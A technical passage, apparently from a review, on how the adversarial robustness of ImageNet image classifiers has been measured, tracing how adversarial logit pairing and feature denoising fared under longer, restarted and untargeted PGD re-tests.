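The general relationship explains why the same test means different things to an attacker and a defender. Let *R*ᵢ be the set of wrong classes that an attacker can reach from image *i*, and |*R*ᵢ| the number of classes in it. If the attacks find everything that is reachable, then

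$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|R_i|}{999}}_{\text{random-target success}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[|R_i| \ge 1\right]}_{\text{untargeted success}}$$

If an attack with random targets succeeds on 98% of images, at least 98% of the images have an adversarial example within the budget. Random targets therefore suited Athalye and colleagues, who were trying to break defenses and did so.

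A low value on the left barely constrains the value on the right. If a defender reports 0.3% random-target success, the right-hand side could be 0.3%, with a few images vulnerable to every target class and the rest to none, or 100%, as in the example.

The example is close to what researchers have measured. In the local linearization experiments, random-target attacks at 4/255 succeeded on 0.4% to 0.5% of images for three differently trained ImageNet networks. If those attacks succeeded in nearly every case where success was possible, the average image had only four or five reachable wrong classes. Untargeted attacks on the same networks caused errors on more than half of the images. The number of reachable wrong classes probably varies widely, with none for many images and dozens for others.

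The choice of target matters in training too. Kannan and colleagues trained on changes that lower the loss on some other label *t*, instead of raising it on the correct one:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$$

Engstrom and colleagues objected that training against random targets no longer approximates the worst case that the min-max formulation calls for. In the example with three reachable classes, a random target would be one of them only once in 333 training images on average, so few training attacks would aim at the network's weak points. Attacks aimed at other classes might still reach some of them by chance. Label leaking was a separate reason to avoid the true label in training, but only for one-step attacks.

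### Other ways to discount trivial errors

Giving every image a random target mostly excludes trivial errors, but it also stops the attacker from choosing the easiest serious error. The dog-breed argument justifies only the exclusion of trivial errors. An attacker who wants the network to mistake a dog for something else entirely may not care whether the result is a teapot or a sofa. A better measure would ignore trivial errors and let the attacker choose any other error.

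The most familiar alternative is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five most probable classes. Kannan and colleagues reported it alongside ordinary accuracy. Their best-known defended network had a white-box accuracy of 27.9% by the ordinary measure and 55.4% by top-5, so for roughly a quarter of the images, the correct label was probably in the top five but not first.

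Those errors were not necessarily trivial. Given a photograph of a Doberman, a network passes the top-5 test if it ranks "teapot" first and "Doberman" second, but fails if it ranks five other dog breeds above "Doberman". The attacks were also not designed for this measure. Once a targeted attack has put its target in first place, it gains nothing from pushing the correct label down to sixth. A proper top-5 test would need an attack that tries to raise five wrong classes above the correct one, and without it Kannan and colleagues' figure is probably too high. Ozbulak and colleagues found that 71% of adversarial examples land in the original top five, but this describes the new label's rank before the attack and does not show where the correct label ranks afterwards.

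Grouping the classes is a more direct answer. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a hierarchical adversarial example as one where the wrong label belongs to a different coarse class from the right one. The researchers used the groups that come with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the definition would work equally well on ImageNet. If *G*(*y*) is the group that contains the correct class, one suitable attack would look for

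$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\left[\max_{i \notin G(y)} z_i(x+\delta) - \max_{j \in G(y)} z_j(x+\delta)\right]$$

For an image of a dog, the attack succeeds if any of the 870 classes outside the canine group gets the highest score. In the earlier example, the network would pass if all three reachable classes were other dog breeds and fail if one of them was a cat. The random-target success rate would be 0.3% in both cases.

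Another option is to measure how serious the errors are. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) measures the distance between the right label and the wrong one by how far up a tree of classes the first branch containing both is. It reports the average distance over misclassified images together with robust accuracy. The experiments used iNaturalist-H, a set of photographs with 1,010 classes arranged in an eight-level biological tree, so the results do not apply directly to ImageNet.

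A 50-step untargeted PGD attack cut the accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 31.40% to 12.33%, but the average severity of its mistakes barely changed, from 3.21 levels to 3.20. Jeanneret and colleagues also designed attacks that aim for particular parts of the tree. The attack aimed at related classes lowered accuracy the most, while the one that tried to move images to a different branch caused the most serious errors but succeeded less often. This fits the idea that the easiest errors to cause tend to be confusions between related classes, which random targets rarely test.

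The average distance has to appear next to accuracy, because it can improve while the network gets worse. An attack that adds many mild errors to a few serious ones makes the average error less severe, even though the network makes more errors.

Any measure based on groups of classes also depends on who chooses the groups. The ImageNet hierarchy puts harmless garter snakes and venomous diamondback rattlesnakes in the same group, and just over half of the adversarial snake images in the 2021 study were misclassified as another class in that group. A test that didn't count those errors would miss some that could get a person killed. Jeanneret and colleagues make a similar point about video surveillance, where labeling "playing" as "running" is harmless but labeling "robbing" as "running" is not. Ordinary untargeted accuracy treats every error alike, which avoids these judgments but counts some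 errors that nobody would mind.

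## Adversarial logit pairing: a ten-step evaluation and its re-test

In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues reported that an ImageNet network trained with adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack at 16/255. They used only targeted attacks, so the claim was narrower than it looked, and they ran each attack for at most ten steps, too few for a reliable figure. In July, after they had released code and trained networks, Engstrom and colleagues ran the same kind of attack for more steps on one of those networks and cut its accuracy to 0.6%.

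### The pairing penalty

The raw class scores *z*ₖ are known as logits. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an attacked image the right label, but does not tell it that the attacked image is a version of one particular original. Kannan and colleagues added this information by penalizing any difference between the two sets of logits. For *m* clean images and their *m* attacked copies, the loss is

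$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+L(\theta,x_i^{adv},y_i)\right]}_{\text{adversarial training on a mixed batch}} + \;\lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\left(z(x_i),\,z(x_i^{adv})\right)}_{\text{pairing penalty}}$$

Here *D* is a distance between two sets of logits and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network scores a photograph of a tabby cat 9 for "tabby" and 7 for "tiger cat", and scores the attacked copy 9 and 2. Both images get the right label with high confidence, so the first part of the loss is small. But the squared distance between the logits is 25, so the penalty pushes the network to give the two images similar logits. The researchers hoped this would make the network rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears, and ignore whatever the attack had added.

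"Adversarial Logit Pairing" also proposed two methods that need no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to pairs of unattacked images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Both add random noise to the training images. These methods add almost no training time, whereas adversarial training with a *k*-step attack takes roughly *k* times as long as normal training.

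### A large gain over a weak baseline

The 27.9% was an Inception v3 network's lowest accuracy across a suite of targeted attacks. A larger network, ResNet-101, reached 30.2%. Accuracy on unchanged images fell slightly, to 72%. The abstract compares the 27.9% with 1.5% for the one-step defense of 2016, but the fairer baseline is the researchers' own multi-step adversarial training without the penalty, which scored 3.9%. Logit pairing still gained 24 percentage points over that baseline.

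Much of this gain may reflect a poor baseline. Later in 2018, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 with adversarial training alone, and it kept 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step random-target attack at the same budget. Their training was intensive, with 30 attack steps per image, no clean images in the batches and 128 GPUs. They caution that the networks and code also differed, so the comparison is between whole systems. Still, adversarial training without a pairing penalty could evidently score far above 3.9% in a ten-step test on ImageNet.

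Kannan and colleagues warned that they had no proof that the true robustness was close to what they had measured, and that new attacks might break their defense. They relied on PGD because they considered it the strongest attack available. But PGD's strength depends on its settings, and breaking the defense did not require a new attack.

### What more steps did

Engstrom and colleagues began with the evaluation code that came with the defense, which ran 20 steps by default, twice as many as the published test. Raising this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until the attack stopped improving or reached 1,000 steps.

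With random targets and a budget of 16/255, this attack moved 98.6% of images into the target class and left 0.6% correctly classified. The re-test also included an untargeted attack, which left 0.1% correctly classified, but did not count that result against the defense because the original claim covered only targeted attacks. An undefended network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget, so the training produced no measurable robustness to perturbations of this size.

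The re-test gave the attacker the same goal, knowledge and budget as the original claim. The attack succeeded on random targets so often that the choice of goal made little difference.

### Why ten steps were too few

To see why the attack took so long, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images. They moved each image by varying amounts in two directions, one given by the sign of the gradient and the other chosen at random, and recorded the loss at each point. Around some images, the defended network's loss was lower close to the original and varied more irregularly than the undefended network's. When they followed attacks step by step, the attack on the defended network still succeeded but generally took longer.

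When the loss surface is smooth, the gradient stays roughly accurate for some distance, and an attack needs only a few steps. On a bumpy surface the gradient soon becomes misleading, so the attack may double back or take many steps to get around a dip. If the tester stops the attack at that stage, they miss an adversarial example that more steps would have found.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* gives a way to measure this bumpiness. It compares the actual loss at a changed image with the loss that the gradient at the original image predicts, and takes the largest error within the budget:

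$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left|L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\right|$$

If γ is zero, the loss surface is flat or evenly sloped throughout the budget, and a single step finds the worst case. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, γ was around 10 after training against one- or two-step attacks and around 0.1 after training against attacks of four or more steps. An error of 10 is large, since a loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.005% for the correct label.

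The pairing penalty allows the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues had described for one-step training. It compares the original image only with the copy that the training attack finds, so the network can lower the penalty by making that attack find a harmless copy. The plots are consistent with this, but they cover only a few images and cannot show how the loss surface formed.

Engstrom and colleagues also noted that logit pairing keeps a loss on clean images, whereas the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues trains the network only on attacked images. Logit pairing therefore doesn't minimize only the worst-case loss. Engstrom and colleagues did not test whether this difference, or the use of targeted attacks in training, had caused the failure.

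### Restarts and step sizes

Later in 2018, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a broader test in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They examined all three logit methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images. They searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, then restarted the best attack many times from random points.

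Nobody had released networks trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so they trained their own. On MNIST, with a budget of 76.5 pixel levels out of 255, the usual attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels. Their strongest attack took 200 steps of 50 levels from each of 10,000 random starting points. Steps that large cross the whole budget in two or three moves, so they can get past small bumps in the loss that would trap an attack with smaller steps. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 levels, they increased the attack from 10 steps of 2 levels to 400 steps of 4 levels, with 100 restarts. All these attacks were untargeted.

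The last column of the table comes from *Square Attack* (2019), which tested the same networks with an attack that uses no gradients. The attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help.

| Network | Usual PGD | Longer PGD, one start | Longer PGD, many starts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
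| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

Neither low-compute method provided much real robustness. On MNIST, adding restarts to the attack reduced measured robustness about as much as running it longer with larger steps. For logit squeezing, the longer attack with larger steps lowered accuracy under attack by 32 percentage points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.

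To see why restarts helped, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on single MNIST images. They marked −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, as the loss above which an error is certain. Above it, the correct label has a probability below one in ten, so one of the other nine classes must be more likely. On some images, only a small share of the starting points led to a loss above this threshold.

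Suppose that one run in a thousand succeeds on a particular image. If *p* is the chance that a run succeeds, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *r* runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^r$$

With *p* = 0.001, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 0.1% for a single run, 1% for ten, 9.5% for a hundred and above 99.99% for 10,000. A tester who tried ten restarts would see almost no change and might reasonably conclude that more would not help. Mądry and colleagues had found that losses clustered tightly across restarts, but mainly in adversarially trained networks, and this did not hold for networks trained with clean logit pairing.

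This is a reason for caution about a more favorable result in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019). The paper attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise and logit squeezing, and found that accuracy leveled off at nine restarts. It also checked that accuracy fell to zero when the attack had no limit on perturbation size. The network's training settings differed from those in the table, so it may well have been more robust. But the unlimited attack detects only severe masking, and nine restarts would miss most of the images on which one run in a thousand succeeds.

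Attacks that don't compute gradients can also overestimate robustness. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, an attack by Uesato and colleagues that estimates the gradient from random samples. One run of SPSA left the two MNIST networks with 44.8% and 54.1% accuracy, far above their true robust accuracy. An estimated gradient can mislead an attack in the same ways as a computed one. Square Attack was much more effective with at most 20,000 queries per image, about a hundredth of the two million gradient steps that the strongest MNIST attack could take.

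### Which variants kept some robustness

Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two related methods that require less computation. On MNIST, networks trained with it kept between 85.7% and 89.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 88.0% to 88.2% for adversarial training alone. With 1,000 test images, differences this small could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the best network with pairing kept 10.7% and the best without it 7.3%, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

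The Tiny ImageNet results bear most directly on the original claim. Mosbach and colleagues compared a network released by Kannan and colleagues, which was trained on full ImageNet and then on Tiny ImageNet, with their own networks, which were trained from scratch. All the defended networks in the table were trained on attacks toward the least-likely class. The tests used random target classes and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

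| Network | No attack | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Released network, clean images plus pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial batches | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial batches plus pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Fully adversarial batches | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
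| Fully adversarial batches plus pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released network ranks first under the ten-step attack but last among the defended networks under the strongest attack. A short attack can therefore make the wrong network look most robust, as well as overstate the robustness of every network tested. The other four defended networks have almost the same accuracy after ten steps, but their accuracy ranges from 9.4% to 16.5% under the strongest attack.

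Unlike the other networks, the released one was never trained to classify attacked images, which entered its loss only through the pairing penalty. Pairing seems to have helped when half the batch was adversarial, where it raised accuracy on attacked images by 4.1 percentage points. When the whole batch was adversarial, it raised that accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 4.2 points.

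In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) found that restraining the logits, without pairing them, recovered more than half of adversarial logit pairing's gain under a ten-step attack. Logit squeezing also restrains the logits, and most of its apparent robustness disappeared under longer attacks, so part of the gain from pairing could be equally fragile.

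Mosbach and colleagues also trained networks on untargeted attacks, to test Engstrom and colleagues' suggestion that targeted training had weakened the defense. The results were mixed, though Mosbach and colleagues describe them as confirmation. With half-adversarial batches and no pairing, untargeted training raised accuracy under the strongest random-target attack from 9.4% to 17.9%. With fully adversarial batches, it lowered accuracy under the same attack from 16.3% to 12.5%. That last network classified only 19.6% of unchanged images correctly, so it had apparently failed to learn the basic task.

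### The models behind the 27.9%

In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the re-test's result for the released network but said the numbers in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues printed this reply and noted that Kannan's group was still investigating those networks.

The reply matters because the two tests differed in more than the number of steps. The 27.9% came from an Inception v3. According to its code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the re-test used a ResNet-v2-50 and ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the re-tested network had also been trained differently, on clean images plus pairing rather than the mixed batches that the original paper mainly recommends.

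Image size probably does not explain the low accuracy. A 64 by 64 image has 12,288 values to change, while the usual input for Inception v3 has about 268,000. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes add up, so the smaller image should give the attacker less to work with. The lack of adversarial images in training is a more serious difference. In the Tiny ImageNet tests, the released network ended at 3.6% accuracy, while the network trained with pairing on half-adversarial batches ended at 13.5%.

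No one measured the headline network's accuracy as 0.6%, and its true accuracy could have been higher. The mixed-batch network on Tiny ImageNet lost about half of its ten-step accuracy under the strongest attack, and a similar loss would have cut the headline network's 27.9% to around 14%. That is only a rough guess from a smaller dataset, and it applies to attacks aimed at a random target class, not to attacks that succeed by causing any error.

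No later account of the unreleased networks seems to have appeared. The publication status of Kannan and colleagues' paper is also slightly unclear. Xie and colleagues cite it as a 2018 conference paper, while calling its robustness "subject to controversy", but dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists it as a preprint, as do Mosbach and colleagues. The code came out in July 2018, according to *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the repository for the tests on three datasets, so the re-test followed within weeks.

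The claim of robustness failed within its own threat model for the networks that outsiders could examine. The original style of test missed this mainly because it stopped after too few steps. Nobody else has been able to check the 27.9% figure, which came from a test that gave badly inflated results on the related networks that were available.

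## Feature denoising: a 2,000-step attack with random targets

Later in 2018, Xie and colleagues reported an ImageNet network that kept 42.6% accuracy at 16/255 after a 2,000-step attack, with 200 times as many steps as Kannan and colleagues had used. No published test seems to contradict this figure under the same conditions, but those conditions were narrow because every attack aimed at a random target class. The abstract gives the accuracy but omits this restriction.

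### The denoising block

Each layer of a classifier produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each region of the image matches some learned pattern. Xie and colleagues compared these maps for ordinary and attacked images. For a photograph of a digital clock, the original map was active mainly around the meaningful parts. After an attack that made the network predict "space heater", the map was also active across regions with nothing relevant in them. The change to the pixels was small, but its effect grew as it passed through the layers.

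They tried to remove this noise inside the network, with an extra block that smooths the feature maps. If *x*ᵢ is the list of feature values at position *i*, the block computes

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = x_i + W y_i$$

The first formula is called non-local means. It replaces the values at each position with a weighted average over all positions in the map, however far away. In the best version, the weights are

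$$f(x_i,x_j)=e^{\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}$$

where θ and φ are learned transformations, *d* is the number of feature channels and 𝒞 is the sum of the weights. Positions with similar features get more weight. Suppose an attack raises one value to 9 at a position that otherwise resembles five others, where the value is 3. If all six get equal weight and the rest get almost none, the average is 4, so most of the spurious activity disappears.

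Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the block adds the average to the original features through a residual connection. Before the addition, a 1×1 convolution, *W*, recombines the average's channels at each position using learned weights. Xie and colleagues put four such blocks into ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer network.

Training failed without the residual connection. Removing the 1×1 convolution reduced accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, which is lower than the same network's accuracy with no denoising. Smoothing the features is therefore not enough to make a network robust. The evidence that the blocks work by removing noise is mostly visual, because the researchers found it hard to measure feature noise in a way that was comparable between networks.

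### Training and results

Xie and colleagues trained their networks only on attacked images, using 30 steps of PGD toward a random class for each image. The step size was 1/255, and each pixel could change by at most 16/255. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that this took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training ResNet-152 without the denoising blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

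The tests covered all 50,000 validation images and again used random targets and a budget of 16/255. A white-box attacker could compute gradients through the denoising blocks, which would not be possible with a non-differentiable filter. The 41.7% in the table comes from *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019), a follow-up by two of the same researchers.

| Network | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
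|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.32% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 65.30% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

Denoising added 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points of accuracy under attack, but it also added 3.0 points on unchanged images. As a share of accuracy without an attack, accuracy after 2,000 steps rose only from about 63% to 65%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a better classifier overall rather than greater resistance to attack.

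Still, the extra layers don't fully explain the gain. Xie and colleagues also tested networks with four ordinary blocks added, and networks with four added blocks that had the 1×1 convolution but no denoising. Under attacks of up to 100 steps, both did worse than networks with any kind of denoising they tested, including simple averages and medians over small neighborhoods. When they trained the networks only on unchanged images, denoising made no clear difference to accuracy (79.08% with it, 78.91% without).

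Results against transfer attacks were similar. The researchers used the five best attacks from the 2017 NIPS competition with a budget of 32/255, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks. ResNet-152 scored 43.1% without denoising and 46.4% with it, while the 2017 competition's winning defense scored 0.04%. A related network won the CAAD 2018 competition.

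### Where the gain over logit pairing came from

The abstract compares feature denoising's 55.7% with logit pairing's 27.9%, a difference of 27.8 points. Published results for other networks make it possible to split this difference into parts.

| Defense | Accuracy in ten-step test | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, Inception v3 | 27.9% | |
| Logit pairing, ResNet-101 | 30.2% | 2.3 points |
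| Adversarial training by Xie and colleagues, ResNet-101 | 49.7% | 19.5 points |
| The same training, ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 2.8 points |
| The same training, ResNet-152 with denoising | 55.7% | 3.2 points |

Denoising accounts for little more than a tenth of the difference. Most of the difference appears in the third row, where the training changes but the type of network stays the same.

Some of those 19.5 points probably come from differences between the tests. Kannan and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy across eight attacks, while Xie and colleagues reported accuracy under one. When Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-101 with logit pairing and the original settings, it scored 38.1% under their own ten-step attack, about 8 points more than the published 30.2%. They thought different attack settings might explain the gap.

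Longer attacks make the effect of training clearer. The retrained logit-pairing network's accuracy fell to 2.1% after 2,000 steps, while Shafahi and colleagues report 35.8% for Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 under an attack with "many iterations". If the two attacks were about equally strong, the change in training added about 34 percentage points, the deeper network 3.4 and denoising another 3.4.

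The gap between the two groups' results for plain adversarial training, 3.9% and 49.7%, is even larger, but their methods differed in several ways.

| | Kannan and colleagues (3.9%) | Xie and colleagues (49.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception v3 | ResNet-101 |
| Training images | Clean and attacked | Attacked only |
| Steps in the training attack | 10 | 30 |
| Images per batch | 1,600 | 4,096 |
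| Optimizer | RMSProp | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Test | Worst of eight attacks, at most ten steps | One ten-step attack |

### Clean images in the training batch

Xie and Yuille tested several of these differences on ResNet-152. They varied the number of steps in the training attack and added clean images to the batches, with and without the pairing penalty. None of the networks in the table has denoising blocks.

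| Training images | Steps in training attack | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | 30 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| Attacked only | 10 | 66.0% | 53.6% | 41.1% | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| Attacked and clean | 30 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Attacked and clean | 10 | 78.4% | 56.6% | 28.8% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Attacked and clean, with pairing | 30 | 73.5% | 48.8% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
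| Attacked and clean, with pairing | 10 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 22.4% | 7.3% | 3.3% |

The fourth network has the highest accuracy after ten steps and the lowest after 2,000. Its ten-step accuracy of 56.6% is higher than even the denoising network's 55.7%, so a ten-step test would have ranked a network with almost no robustness above the denoising network.

Leaving clean images out of the training batches made the most difference. It raised 2,000-step accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2% with 30-step training, and from 3.2% to 36.8% with ten-step training. Using 30 training steps instead of ten added 17.7 points when the batches included clean images, but only 2.4 points when they did not.

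The pairing penalty did little to improve robustness. With ten-step training, it lowered accuracy in the ten-step test by about 9 points and left 2,000-step accuracy almost unchanged. With 30-step training, it raised 2,000-step accuracy by 2.1 points. Neither result reproduced the 24-point advantage that Kannan and colleagues had reported for pairing.

This leaves their 3.9% baseline unexplained. The fourth network was also trained with mixed batches and a ten-step attack, yet it scored 56.6% in a ten-step test, so those two choices alone cannot have caused such a low score. The cause could be the type of network, the optimizer, the suite of attacks or some detail of the code. The attacks on the original baseline may also have come close to measuring its true robustness, while gradient masking protected Xie and Yuille's version until the attack was much longer. The 3.2% score after 2,000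 steps would fit this explanation, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

Xie and Yuille blamed the harm from clean images on batch normalization, a layer that rescales each feature using its mean and variance across the batch. Attacked images tend to produce larger means and variances than clean ones, so the statistics of a mixed batch suit neither. Two experiments support this. When the network kept separate statistics for clean and attacked images, mixed-batch training reached 38.3% accuracy against the 2,000-step attack, evaluated with the statistics for attacked images. When the researchers normalized each image on its own, it reached 39.0% against the attack and 67.5% on clean images.

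This explains the low accuracy under long attacks better than it explains the high accuracy under short ones, which looks like gradient masking. The problem also depends on the perturbation budget. Xie and Yuille found that at 8/255, networks trained on mixed batches could withstand strong attacks without any special treatment.

A change to batch normalization also brought a plain network close to the denoising network's result. During testing, batch normalization layers use averages stored during training instead of the current batch's statistics. Xie and Yuille switched to the stored averages for the last ten of 110 passes through the training data, which raised the plain ResNet-152 from 39.2% to 42.2% without extra computation. The denoising network reached 42.6%. With the same change, a 200-layer network reached 43.8% and a 638-layer network 46.7%. Denoising might have added to these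 gains, but Xie and Yuille did not test the combination.

### What 2,000 steps establish

More attack steps had sharply lowered the accuracy of logit pairing, but they had little effect on the plain ResNet-152. Going from 500 to 2,000 steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points, or about 200 of the 50,000 images. Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so a longer attack would probably not change the result much. By contrast, the network trained on mixed batches with a 30-step attack lost another 5.7 points between 500 and 2,000 steps, so even the remaining 20.9% may overstate its robustness.

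Ten steps were clearly too few for any of these networks, partly because the attack could not move pixel values far enough. It started from a random point within the budget and used steps of 1.6 levels, so it could move each pixel value by at most 16 levels. From a random start, the far edge of the budget can be up to 32 levels away. If the attack pushes steadily in one direction, about half of the values cannot reach the edge in ten steps. An attack with 100 steps of one level can reach it from any starting point.

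A flat curve shows only that one search has settled. Different starting points might break more images, as they did for logit squeezing. The more serious limitation is that the attack kept the same randomly chosen target for all 2,000 steps. More steps cannot correct for that, and an untargeted attack reduced the published denoising network's accuracy to 7.5%.

The test also closely resembled the training. Both used random targets, a budget of 16/255 and, except in the ten-step test, a step size of 1/255. The 2,000-step attack is far more thorough than the 30-step attack used in training, but it searches for the same kind of failure.

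### Later use of the protocol and outside tests

Xie and Yuille kept the random targets, the 16/255 budget and the 2,000 steps, and by 2019 were calling this the "standard protocol". Their experiments are good evidence about how training choices affect resistance to random-target attacks. It is less clear whether the same choices would help as much against an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

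Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, adopted only part of the protocol. They tested at 16/255 with random targets, but stopped at 100 steps and added untargeted attacks, which they considered much stronger. In training, they aimed each attack at the most confusing class, the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability. This is closer to an untargeted attack than a random target is. Each training attack took only two steps of eight pixel levels, and they also moved some of the probability in the training labels from the correct class to the others.

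This training took far less compute, about two days on eight GPUs for a 50-layer network. Under random-target attacks, Wang and Zhang's ResNet-152 scored 46.5% after 10 steps and 26.6% after 100, compared with 52.5% and 41.7% for Xie and colleagues' version without denoising. Wang and Zhang suggested that the other network did better partly because it was trained against random-target attacks, the kind used in the test. Its heavier training may matter just as much. The accuracy of Wang and Zhang's network fell nearly 20 points between 10 and 100 steps, so a longer attack might well have lowered it further.

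Shafahi and colleagues instead trained and tested with untargeted attacks at budgets of 2/255 to 7/255, arguing that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* comes closest to an outside check of the random-target claim. The researchers attacked the published networks at 16/255 with random targets, using 200 steps of decreasing size and 20 random starts for each of 1,000 images. Under this attack, the denoising network classified 38.0% of the images as the target class, and the version without denoising did so for 40.0%.

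These are targeted success rates, so they do not directly test the 42.6% accuracy. Only a success rate above 57.4% would have contradicted that figure, at least for those images, and the measured 38.0% is consistent with it if about 19% of images ended up in some other wrong class. An attacker could still force an arbitrary label on more than a third of the images, but the same kind of attack had succeeded on 98.6% with the released logit-pairing network.

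## Untargeted re-tests at 16/255 and the move to 4/255

Chongli Qin and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, who measured the 38.0%, also ran an untargeted attack on the denoising network, which left only 7.5% of images correctly classified. They published both results in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), along with a defense of their own. Their defense did no better at 16/255, with 6.1%, but it reached 47.0% at 4/255, and they argued that 16/255 was too large a budget to be a sensible test. Other groups were also moving to smaller budgets around this time, which raised accuracy figures and made new results hard to compare with old ones.

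### Six networks at two budgets

Qin and colleagues compared three training methods at each budget, always with a 152-layer ResNet. At 16/255 they attacked the two networks that Xie and colleagues had published, one with denoising blocks and one without. They trained the other four networks themselves, including new adversarial training and denoising networks for 4/255.

| Budget | Training method | Steps in training attack | No attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random targets |
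|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Denoising | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255 | Local linearity | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Denoising | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Local linearity | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

Both attacks used 200 steps and 20 random starts on the same 1,000 images. Qin and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the score-difference losses given earlier, and replaced the sign of the gradient with Adam, an optimizer that scales each step using a running record of past gradients. They had found that both changes lowered accuracy further.

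There are now three quite different figures for the published denoising network at 16/255.

| What the figure counts | Share of images | Attack | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that did not end up in the random target class | 62.0% | 200 steps, 20 starts | 1,000 |
| Images that kept the correct label under a random-target attack | 42.6% | 2,000 steps | 50,000 |
| Images that kept the correct label under an untargeted attack | 7.5% | 200 steps, 20 starts | 1,000 |

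These figures come from different attack runs, and the 42.6% also comes from a different set of images, so subtracting one from another does not give the size of any real group of images. The 62.0% also overstates robustness, because the network misclassified 33.2% of the 1,000 images before any attack, and most of those probably count as having resisted the targeted attack.

The switch from a random-target to an untargeted attack probably explains most of the fall from 42.6% to 7.5%. The re-test's random-target attack used the same optimizer, number of steps and random starts as its untargeted attack, but reached its target on only 38.0% of images. The better optimizer and extra starts may also have contributed, but it is hard to say how much because Qin and colleagues did not report accuracy under their random-target attack.

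The 7.5% is low, but an undefended network does far worse. Shafahi and colleagues found that a 50-step untargeted attack left an ordinary ResNet-50 with about 0.05% accuracy at only 2/255. Adversarial training at 16/255 therefore provided some robustness, but it protected very few images from an attacker who accepts any wrong label. The untargeted attack made the denoising network misclassify 89% of the images it had classified correctly. For the other two networks trained at 16/255, the figures were 90% and 88%.

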